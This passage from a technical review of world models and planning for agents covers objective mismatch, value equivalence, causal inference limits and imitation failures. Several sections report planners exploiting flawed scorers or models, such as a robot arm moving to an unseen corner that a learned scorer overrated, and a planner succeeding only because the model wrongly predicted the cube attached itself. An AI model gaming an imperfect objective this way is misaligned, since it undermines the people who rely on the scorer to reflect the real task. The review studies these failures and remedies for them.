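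Alrasheed and colleagues blame the score, which is based on distance to the target position. A robot may have to move its gripper away from that position before it can grasp an object, and the score penalises this movement. When the target is far away, good and bad five-step sequences also end at similar distances from it, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them. A value function would instead measure how much of the task remained after the fifth step.

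One remedy is to simulate further. In the ranking test, a 20-step rollout put the expert ahead of all 100 random sequences for targets 20 steps away. Longer rollouts also helped the robot when its only target was an image of the completed task, but nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration helped more:

| Target for the learned V-JEPA 2.1 model | Steps simulated | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the completed task | 5 | 30% |
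| Image of the completed task, same computing budget | 30 | 47% |
| Image of the completed task, six times the budget | 30 | 52% |
| Subgoals five steps ahead | 5 | 76% |

Even with perfect prediction, longer rollouts raised success but did not solve every task. On eight of the tasks, with targets 20 steps ahead, success rose from 4% to 55% when the real simulator's rollouts were extended from five steps to 20.

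The subgoals came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, so the expert had already worked out which intermediate states lead to success. Alrasheed and colleagues describe finding such subgoals without a demonstration as an open problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also predicts that progress on long tasks will come from planning in larger units, such as subgoals, rather than from longer rollouts. Good prediction was still essential. In a separate comparison, an untrained predictor given the same kind of subgoals succeeded in 0.8% of episodes, compared with 76% for trained predictors.

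All these trials used one simulated arm, and most comparisons relied on a single training run. The study also did not test systems that learn their representation of the world together with the objective they plan for, such as TD-MPC2, a later version of TD-MPC.

### Better scores and better searches

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested the effect of the score more directly. In a simulated maze of two rooms joined by a door, a planner using a learned model and a distance score reached 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. Singh kept the model but replaced the distance score with an estimate, learned from pairs of frames in recorded episodes, of the number of steps needed to get from one image to another. Success rose to 98%. This estimate is in effect a value function. On average, it was 24% higher for points on opposite sides of the wall than for points equally far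 apart in the same room, whereas the distance score was slightly lower for points on opposite sides.

The result comes from 50 episodes in one small maze. With another team's less accurate model, the learned estimate raised success from 14% to only 34%. But many researchers have reached a similar diagnosis. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) lists a dozen attempts to fix planners of this type. They either retrain the encoder so that distance reflects progress or learn a separate score. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) retrains the encoder so that distances between encoded states approximate a value function, and reports better planning than with encoders trained only for prediction. It also warns that its method is biased in environments with random events.

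Even a perfect world model is of little use if the search never finds a good action for it to evaluate. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced a learned model with the true dynamics in two tasks, navigating a two-room maze and pushing a cube. Success fell from 88% to 86% in the maze and rose from 66% to 77% with the cube. In 86 of the 87 maze failures and 127 of the 139 cube failures, the search had no successful candidate at either of the two points where *IMWM* recorded its candidates. When the learned model was used with guidance from demonstrations about which actions to try, success rose to 99% in the maze and 95% with the cube.

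Gao and colleagues conclude that the search limited performance, because the score nearly always picked a successful candidate when the candidates included one. But the search uses the score to decide where to sample next, so a misleading score could have steered it away from good actions. Alrasheed and colleagues found that a search ten times larger still failed in all 60 episodes of three difficult tasks, which suggests that adding candidates is often not enough.

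For a short task, a perfect model and a simple planner may be all an agent needs. In *Modeling What Changes* (2026), a planner that looked 15 steps ahead had to push an object to within 5 centimetres of a goal. With the true simulator, it solved every episode in about 11 steps, so the solution fitted within its lookahead. With either of two learned models, the same planner initially solved none.

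### Letting a policy propose the actions

Another way to narrow the search is to have a trained policy propose actions. Alrasheed and colleagues tried this with π0, a model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, after fine-tuning it on Meta-World demonstrations. The policy alone succeeded in 65% of episodes. In the combined system, the policy generated eight action sequences at each step, and the world model selected the one whose predicted states came closest to a subgoal five steps ahead. The success rate rose to 77% and did not fall on any task. With an untrained predictor in place of the world model, the system did worse than the policy alone.

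On the seven tasks where the policy had the most room to improve, using the learned world model to select among the policy's proposals achieved 82% of the gain from using the real simulator, so perfect prediction would have added little. The quality of the proposals mattered more. Selection raised success from 25% to 49% on close variants of the training tasks, but only from 2.5% to about 6% on tasks with new objects or movements. On a handle-pulling task that was not in the training data, the policy failed all 20 episodes, both on its own and with the real simulator selecting among its proposals.

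## Does a lower prediction error lead to better decisions?

Alrasheed and colleagues could replace their learned models with the real simulator, but the designer of a working robot has no perfect simulator. The designer can only lower the learned model's prediction error, which usually means its average error over recorded data. That average includes errors in every detail of a situation, even though a decision may depend on a single detail.

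Suppose two models each forecast 1,000 yes-or-no facts about a harbour every morning, and each fact is true on half of all mornings. One fact, whether a sandbank has shifted into the channel, determines whether the ferry can sail safely. The other 999 are irrelevant to the ferry, such as whether a gull is sitting on a particular post. The first model forecasts all the irrelevant facts perfectly but always gives the sandbank a 50% chance of being in the way. The second forecasts the sandbank perfectly and gives 50% for everything else. The first model's average log score is 0.0007 per fact and the second's is 0.69 (lower is better), so the first scores about a thousand times better, even though only the second helps decide whether the ferry should sail.

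Suppose cancelling costs 10,000 euros and hitting the sandbank costs 50,000. A captain with the first model cancels every morning and loses 10,000 euros a day, while a captain with the second cancels only when the sandbank is there and loses 5,000 a day on average. A better forecast of the sandbank would still improve decisions, but it would hardly change the average score.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that learn a model from data and then plan with it. Training pushes the model to give a high probability to the next recorded state, while the agent's score is its success at a task. In their experiments, which included balancing a pole on a cart, a better log score did not always go with better control. A model can be accurate enough for one task while being wrong about most of the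 world, or have a low overall error but be too inaccurate in the few states the task involves. Their first remedy was to give some training examples more weight than others.

The agent's own choices also affect which errors matter. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that an agent may seek out the small share of states where an accurate model is wrong, or may never encounter the errors of a poor one. They therefore train the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. An algorithm loosely based on this objective roughly matched earlier methods and beat them on some tasks that needed a lot of exploration.

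Ordinary one-step prediction has a theoretical defence. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a review of the problem, notes that learning from single transitions is optimal from a Bayesian viewpoint, because they contain everything the data can reveal about the environment and the best policy. An ideal reasoner that weighed every possible model would lose nothing by learning this way, but a neural network of limited size must represent some details at the expense of others, and training on average error favours the ones that are common in the data.

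### Modelling only what affects value

If a network cannot represent everything, it could represent only what matters for the decision. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise by using the Bellman update, the basic step of the planning calculations described earlier. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, the update is

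(Tv)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. The probabilities P enter only through the average of v over the next states, so a model may get the probabilities wrong as long as that average comes out right.

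Suppose a ferry docks at berth 3 nine times in ten and otherwise at berth 4. A model that always predicts berth 4 gives berth 3 a probability of zero, so it gets an infinite log-score penalty the first time the ferry docks there. But if both berths are worth the same to the company, the model produces the same Bellman update as the true probabilities, and a planner can use it without making worse decisions.

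Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle underlies several successful systems, including MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns its own model of the game. MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and good moves, without requiring it to reproduce the board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this approach with classical methods, which train a model without considering how an agent will use it and so may model irrelevant parts of the environment.

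A value-equivalent model can fail when the task changes. If the company moves its ticket office to berth 3, the two berths no longer have the same value, and the model that always predicts berth 4 gives wrong answers. As the set of functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the environment. If the set includes every function of the state, and the policies between them try every action, only a model with the true probabilities is equivalent. (When v is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, the update contains the probability of reaching that state.) The freight company and the coastguard could therefore share an accurate model of the sea, but each might need its own value-equivalent one. Value equivalence suits an agent with a fixed task, but competent agency requires varied goals, and the more varied they are, the more a model has to predict correctly.

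### What happens when the models have to act

Several recent studies have measured prediction and task success on the same models. *World-in-World* tests video generators as planning aids. An agent proposes several plans, the video generator produces images of each plan's outcome, and the agent carries out the plan whose images score best. In one task, the agent moves around a house to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. Over 551 episodes, an agent without a video generator succeeded 50% of the time and took 6.2 steps on average. With the best video generator, it succeeded 65% of the time and took 4.1 steps on average.

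In the headline finding, "visual quality" is the average of two automatic ratings designed to match people's taste in images, so it doesn't measure prediction. "Controllability" is the similarity between the images an action-conditioned model predicts for an action and the images the agent then sees, so a higher score means a lower prediction error. Success rose as that error fell, so the benchmark is evidence that accurate images help and that attractive ones don't help much.

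Its second finding supports the same conclusion. Training on records of actions and the observations that followed helped more than switching to a better video generator. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 61% on the recognition task after this training, compared with just under 60% for a much larger generator without it. The third finding is that considering more imagined futures helped. Success with the small model rose from 53% to 61% as the average number of imagined futures per episode rose from 3 to 11. Handling objects was harder, and the best world model raised a strong robot controller's success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more episodes out of 200.

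*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) found a much weaker connection between prediction error and success in a simpler environment, the two-room maze from the previous section. Singh reproduced LeWorldModel, which compresses images into short lists of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. He compared an early version whose training data left out most of the actions, the original team's released model, and a corrected version. The table gives each model's one-step error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and its success in reaching goals 25 and 100 frames ahead.

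| Version | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, success rose as prediction error fell. For far goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin, and Singh's test showed no clear difference between the other two. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models overshot the goal and finished farther from it, on average, than an agent acting at random. This may be because a more accurate model gives the planner sharper differences between options, so the planner commits to extreme actions, but Singh did not test this explanation.

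The far-goal result may not be due to accuracy. The successful early model saw one image at a time and the other two saw three, which could explain the difference. Each version was also trained only once, and each success rate comes from 50 episodes. Singh's work on a better planning score, described in the previous section, also suggests that accuracy was not the cause. With a score that didn't mislead the planner, the more accurate of two models reached far more of the distant goals.

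Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated the contributions of the model, the score and the search. For two released models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, they recorded the action sequences that each planner considered in 144 episodes per task. They then ran each sequence in the simulator from the same starting point to see which worked. In a maze task with a small search, JEPA-WM's final candidates included a successful sequence in 90% of episodes, but the candidate with the best score succeeded in only 56%.

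To find out how much of this was due to prediction error, they scored each sequence on the image it really led to instead of the predicted one. They measured regret, which is 0 if the top-scoring candidate is always the best one and 1 if it is no better than a random pick. In the maze, using the true images cut regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so better prediction would have improved the choices a great deal. In a task where a T-shaped block must be pushed into place, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. The score compares images in a way that doesn't reflect progress with the block, so the choices would have been poor even with perfect prediction. Whether lower error led to better decisions thus depended on the task, even with the same type of model and the same planner.

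A high success rate can hide all this. In the maze, with a larger search, JEPA-WM succeeded in 77.1% of episodes when the agent carried out a single plan to the end. When the agent stopped after each part of the plan, looked at the result and planned again, success rose to 91.0%. Yet the candidate with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than one drawn at random from the final set. The score had still helped to guide the search towards good sequences, and replanning corrected many of the mistakes. Zhang and Li also trained two new scores that ranked a fixed set of candidates better, but neither raised the success rate.

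These studies compare world models with one another, or a planner with and without a world model. The more basic comparison is between an agent that predicts and one that maps observations directly to actions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* catalogues 160 benchmarks and finds only 11 that explicitly make this comparison and another 11 that partly do. The count of 11 explicit comparisons may be too high, since several are reasoning tests from 2019 to 2022 in which no robot acts. Only four of the 160 benchmarks turn a prediction into an action and score the result.

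### Why searching harder can make things worse

A planner compares many options and takes the one that looks best. Suppose that 10 options are equally good, and that the model's estimate of each has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best is likely to have a large positive error, and on average the planner overrates it by about 1.5. With 1,000 options, the average is about 3.2. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse.

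The curse by itself causes overestimates more than bad choices. If the options also differ in true value, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 10 has a true value about 1.1 above average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 2.3 above. The planner's estimates of these gains are twice as high, but searching more options still leads to a better choice.

Searching more does harm when the errors are larger for some options than for others. Suppose a ferry company's planner is choosing among 100 familiar routes, each truly worth 0, and some untried routes, each truly worth −2. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar routes and 1 for the untried ones. The highest estimate for a familiar route is about 0.25. With 10 untried routes, the highest estimate among them averages about −0.5, so the planner usually picks a familiar route. With 1,000 untried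 routes, it averages about 1.2, so the planner picks an untried route and loses 2, even though its model is as accurate as before.

The same arithmetic applies in science. Suppose a laboratory wants a protein that binds to a certain target, and one in 10,000 candidate sequences does so. The laboratory screens the candidates with a program that predicts protein structures. The program passes every sequence that binds and wrongly passes one in 1,000 of the rest, so it is right 99.9% of the time. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes one that works and about ten that don't, so roughly 90% of the laboratory's tests fail. A design program that kept adjusting sequences to improve their scores from the predictor, instead of sampling them at random, could do even worse, because its search would favor sequences that the predictor wrongly scores well, as well as ones that bind.

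In reinforcement learning, this is usually called model exploitation. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner trained inside a fixed world model to move a cube with a robot arm. Inspecting the failures showed that the model predicted the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. Better search could not have corrected this, because missing the cube worked as well as grasping it in the model.

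*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an imperfect model is almost always exploitable, meaning that some policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. If an agent can choose among all policies that depend on the current state, including those that randomize among actions, the only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly despite their errors, and cases where every policy is equally good. The result still holds if the agent chooses only among policies close to the best.

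The proof compares how a small change to a policy, such as making one action slightly more likely in one state, affects the policy's value in the model and in reality. If some small change raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the paper shows that all policies must rank the same in the model as in reality.

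This shows only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies may differ by a tiny amount, and a planner may never have to choose between them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also limits how large a reversal can be. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the agent looks about ten steps ahead. If the model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than 0.001 in total variation (the largest possible error in the probability of any set of outcomes), then in any reversal, the gap between the two policies is at most about a tenth of one step's maximum reward in at least one of the model and the real environment. The limit gets weaker for longer plans. It also depends on the model's largest error across all states and actions, so a low average error doesn't guarantee it.

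### A planner that fails more as it searches harder

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured the damage directly. At each step, its planner started with the plan of a policy that copies demonstrations, generated 256 noisy variations and scored each one over the next 20 steps. It then averaged the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Gentle search gave them only slightly more weight, while hard search gave nearly all the weight to the top few. The planner used the real simulator, so its predictions of what its actions would do were always correct. Only the scorer was imperfect. It was a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of recordings to predict which of two stretches of behaviour was better.

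In a drawer-opening task, copying the demonstrations succeeded in all 10 runs and earned an average reward of 898. Hard search with a perfect scorer raised the average to 1,090. With a scorer trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons, gentle search earned 707 and hard search 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. In some of those 9 runs, the arm had moved to a corner that never appeared in the data and that the scorer rated highly.

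A scorer trained on one person's 300 comparisons did even worse. It was 97% accurate on comparisons not used in its training, the best of any scorer in the study, but hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The person had been unable to choose between the recordings in 55 of the 300 pairs. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they did so only for the pairs the person had decided. The planner needed the close comparisons, which don't count in an accuracy figure based on decided pairs.

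Accuracy on held-out data did not reveal how poorly the scorer would rate the planner's options, because those options differed from the held-out cases. The scorer trained on 500 comparisons judged 88% of the held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards across the 256 variations the planner was choosing from. A scorer for a simulated hopping robot did much worse on recorded data, but its correlation on the planner's options was 0.66.

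Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on the damage. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across N options, and suppose that the planner spreads its weight equally over the k best-looking ones. Then the gain the planner expects and the gain it really gets can differ by at most

σ × √(N/k − 1).

The limit is about 16σ if the planner puts all its weight on the best-looking of 256 options, and 1.7σ if it spreads its weight over the best-looking 64. The 16σ figure is the worst case, where nearly all the error falls on the option the planner chooses. If the errors were independent and random and all the options were equally good, the planner would overrate its chosen option by about 2.8σ.

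Hard search did help on a window-opening task, regardless of how many comparisons the scorer was trained on. With 2,000 comparisons, it became safe on the drawer task, but not on a plate-sliding task. The agent in *World-in-World* also did better when it considered more futures, but it considered only about 11 in a whole episode. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, errors in the physics model did less harm than errors in the scorer. With a learned physics model and a perfect scorer, hard search on the drawer task still earned 1,013, compared with 898 for copying the demonstrations.

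### Planning with caution

The standard remedy for model exploitation is to make the planner pessimistic by subtracting a penalty from each estimate that grows with its uncertainty. In the example of the untried routes, subtracting two standard deviations lowers the best familiar route's score to about 0.05 and the best untried route's to about −0.8, so the planner returns to a familiar route. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes two pessimistic methods. MOReL adds a dead end wherever the model is too uncertain, so the agent learns to avoid those areas. Robust planning chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across a range of possible models.

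Pessimism requires an estimate of the model's uncertainty. One common method trains several copies of the model from different random starting points and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error. Bakshi and Bose tested this with five scorers, subtracting one standard deviation from their average score. They compared it with a calibrated rule, which checks how often the scorer correctly orders 100 pairs of the planner's own options and uses the result to limit how hard the planner searches. The table shows the average reward on the drawer task and how often the drawer opened.

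| Method | Scorer from 500 computer-generated comparisons | Scorer from 300 human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| Hard search, penalty for disagreement | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) |
| Search set by the calibrated rule | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) |

The penalty for disagreement prevented the planner from failing in the first case but hardly helped in the second. Scorers trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores can match and all be wrong. In these experiments, the disagreement between scorers understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

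The calibrated rule was the safest method in the study because it searched very little. With the human comparisons it did not search at all, and on the window task, where searching helps, it lost some of the benefit. None of its results in the table beats copying the demonstrations. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) lists the need for pessimism among the theoretical limitations of learning from a fixed set of data. A pessimistic agent avoids bad actions that its data don't cover, but it also misses good ones.

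The rule also needs reliable rankings. The results in the table come from pairs that the researchers ranked by their true reward, which wouldn't be available to a robot in use. When the person whose comparisons had trained the scorer ranked the pairs instead, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. It again opened in all 10 when a second person ranked the pairs, and also when the researchers corrected for the many pairs that the first person had called ties.

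Language-model agents face a similar problem when they consult a world model before acting. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent in text-based environments either no predictions, unreliable predictions or perfect ones, and checked how often it chose the same action as a teacher. The agent matched the teacher more often with perfect predictions than with none, and less often with unreliable ones. Their system therefore shows the agent a prediction only if the world model assigned its words a high enough average probability. It also records what happened after each action and uses the record to improve later predictions. The full system had higher task success than the other world-model methods they tested, but its filter still lets through wrong predictions to which the world model assigned a high probability.

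The most effective remedies used new data on the behaviour the planner produced. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 comparisons, let the planner act with it, and added 250 comparisons of the resulting behaviour. Hard search then earned 834, compared with 504 when the same number of comparisons all came from the original data. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised this to 975, better than copying the demonstrations and about as good as using 2,000 of the original comparisons.

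*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports a similar gain from correcting the model itself. The researchers ran the trained planner, collected the resulting data, including the failed grasps, and retrained the world model and then the planner. On the harder cube tasks, success rose from 83% to 89% with LeWorldModel and from 67% to 85% with another model, PLDM. LeWorldModel also predicted far fewer cubes attaching themselves to the arm. In both studies, the system had to act on its mistaken estimates before anyone could collect the data that corrected them.

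## Can passive data teach a system what its own actions would do?

Data on a planner's own behaviour can correct mistakes caused by gaps in the records. But even a system that predicts the records perfectly can misjudge what its own actions would do, because other people chose the recorded actions, often for reasons the records leave out.

Suppose that half the patients with a disease have a severe form of it. Doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. The treatment works in both groups, raising the recovery rate from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Out of 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

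| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 225 | 50 | 20 |
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| All | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 380 (76%) |

If the records leave out severity, a predictor has only the bottom row to learn from. Its best forecast is a 54% chance of recovery for a treated patient and 76% for an untreated one. Both forecasts are right as long as the doctors keep deciding whom to treat, because treatment is a sign that the case is severe.

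Now suppose the hospital chooses whichever option has the higher forecast. It stops treating anyone, and 60% of patients recover instead of the predicted 76%, because the untreated group now includes all the severe cases. Treating everyone would have given 70%. The overall rate was 65% under the doctors' old habits, so the hospital has made things worse by following a forecast that was accurate only under those habits.

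In symbols, P(recovery | treated) is 54%, while P(recovery | do(treat)) is 70%. An action-conditioned model trained on these records would still return 54% when given "treat" as its input. This problem doesn't arise in the environments that Richens and colleagues study, because the agent sees the full state and no hidden factor can influence both the action and its result.

If the records include severity, the hospital can correct the forecast. It takes the recovery rate of treated patients in each severity group, weights it by that group's share of all patients, and adds the results: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. This assumes that severity affected the treatment and not the other way round. If the doctors had recorded severity a week after treatment, the same calculation could give a wrong answer, and the hospital couldn't detect the error from the data alone.

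### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers. The first is about seeing, such as how often treated patients recover. The second is about doing, such as how many patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone. The third is about imagining, such as whether a particular patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa et al., 2020) places supervised learning on the first layer and reinforcement learning on the second.

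They also prove that, for almost all causal models, complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer the questions on the layers above it. For nearly any model, there is another that would produce exactly the same records but respond differently to interventions.

The treatment example has a twin of this kind, in which all patients are alike, doctors decide whether to treat by tossing a coin, and treatment cuts the recovery rate from 76% to 54%. The records are the same as in the original example: half the patients are treated, and 54% of them recover, compared with 76% of the untreated. A predictor with unlimited records of treatment and recovery could not tell the two worlds apart, but the hospital should treat everyone in the original world and nobody in the twin.

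Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which a harmful drug looks beneficial in patient records. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps only the quarter of patients who are naturally resistant to the disease. Doctors prescribe it mostly for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this example.

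*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, in one family of models with n variables, a system with infinite observational data would still need extra information to answer questions about interventions. The amount needed grows in proportion to n². This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that training on observational prediction usually leaves such a large gap.

Under the hierarchy theorem, a system can still learn about causes from records if they are combined with assumptions or with data from real interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an old adage, "no causes-in, no causes-out". One such assumption might be that doctors looked only at severity. There are formal rules for working out which questions one can answer from a given set of assumptions and records.

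### Self-delusion

A model that learns to predict an expert's actions runs into the same problem when it acts in the expert's place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. Recordings of the expert show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

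A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When it observes the expert opening box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, in line with the recordings, and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It treats its own random choice as if it came from someone who knew where the prize was, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

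The remedy is to stop counting the model's own actions as evidence. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the action and o what the model then observes. When the expert acts, the correct update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is the chance that the expert would take this action if the prize were at θ. When the model chose the action itself, that factor has to go:

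P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but it no longer treats opening the box as evidence about what is inside. Before looking, it therefore gives the prize a probability of one half.

The error can build up over a longer task. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the data plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This loss should divide by three the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best. But the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, so a model that counts its own play as evidence also multiplies the odds by six, and they double overall.

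In two of three runs of 20 plays, the model with this flaw settled on a wrong machine. In one of those two runs, it played the same machine 19 times, although it won only five times. With the corrected rule, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of the three runs.

A language model can make a similar mistake when its own text becomes part of its input. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. If a model generates that sentence by chance, it may then predict the next words as if an informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding such text to the training data would reinforce the model's mistakes, but they expect the effect to be small when the model's other observations already reveal most of what an informed writer would know.

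They also propose a way to train a model without this flaw. The model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then says what they would have done at that point. The model's penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the expert's action, but the history continues from the model's own action. This method requires an expert to be available during training.

Recordings can't take the expert's place. If the model opens box 2 but the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. The trainers can't switch to a recording where the expert opened box 2, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that one. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues left the problem open, saying a solution would need assumptions about the hidden factors. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement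 Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) confirms, for a setting where the expert acts on hidden context, that simple copying generally produces a different policy from the corrected one.

### Braking when the brake light is on

An imitator can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person, with the dashboard in view. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network is driving and a pedestrian steps out, the car doesn't brake, because the light is off until someone brakes.

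De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification and cite results from another team's driving simulator showing the same pattern. One imitator received only the current scene, while the other also received the car's past positions.

| Imitator | Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current scene only | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |
| Current scene and history | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |

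The collision counts varied widely, but the imitator with the lower prediction error drove about half as far as the other. Choosing between the two by an open-loop test would have selected the worse driver. De Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in the video game Pong. When they displayed the player's previous action on the screen, the network predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings more accurately but earned less reward when it played.

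Fixing this requires finding out which inputs the expert responds to. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act on any of them. They then gather information that the recordings don't contain, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where policies based on different subsets disagree most, or by running those policies in the environment and comparing their rewards.

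*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) solves a narrower version of the problem using recordings alone, which is possible because the researchers already knew that the previous action was the misleading input. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) need to set the system's starting state, but they don't need a reward or an expert to question.

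### Copying the winners

Another way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it predict what successful people did. A Decision Transformer, for instance, learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current situation and the reward still to come. To use it as an agent, the user specifies a high reward and carries out the actions it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can fail badly when results depend on chance.

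Suppose 10,000 people each need 100 euros by Friday. 9,900 of them buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning 100 euros, and the other 100 work an extra shift that always pays 100 euros. About 990 ticket buyers and all 100 workers get the money, so 91% of the successful people bought a ticket. A system that imitates successful people will therefore buy a ticket 91% of the time. It will get the money only 18% of the time, even though working the shift would get it every time.

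The records correctly show that tickets succeed 10% of the time and shifts 100%, and no hidden factor distorts these rates. A chooser who compared the chance of success given each action would work the shift. The mistake is to compare the chance of each action given success, which also depends on how many people tried each action.

In Paster and colleagues' example, the data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but has an average reward of −2.5. A system asked for a reward of exactly 1 takes the gamble a third of the time, no matter how much data it has, so its average reward is −0.17.

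"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that a system trained to imitate the actions that preceded a desired outcome reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that someone achieved it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to their actions. A lottery fails this condition because a ticket buyer's success reveals that the ticket won. An environment without chance always meets it, since repeating the same actions gives the same result. Most of the benchmarks on which these systems had done well involved little or no chance.

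Paster and colleagues remedy this problem using only recorded data. They sort the episodes into groups so that an episode's group does not depend on its luck. They then ask the system for actions from groups with a high average reward, and that average includes both lucky and unlucky gamblers. In the game Connect Four, against an opponent that played partly at random, this raised the average score from 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. In the puzzle game 2048, it raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81.

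### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl has argued that any system which only fits observed data stays on the first layer of his hierarchy, whatever its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". For example, a language model trained on a report of a randomised trial is learning from a description of an intervention. If the training text included a report of a good trial of the treatment in the example above, an accurate predictor of that text could learn the reported recovery rates of about 70% and 60%. Video of people pushing and dropping objects can help in the same way, if whatever made them act didn't also affect the outcome.

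This only covers interventions that someone has already tried and recorded. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a passive learner can also pick up a general strategy for doing experiments. They tested this with systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert.

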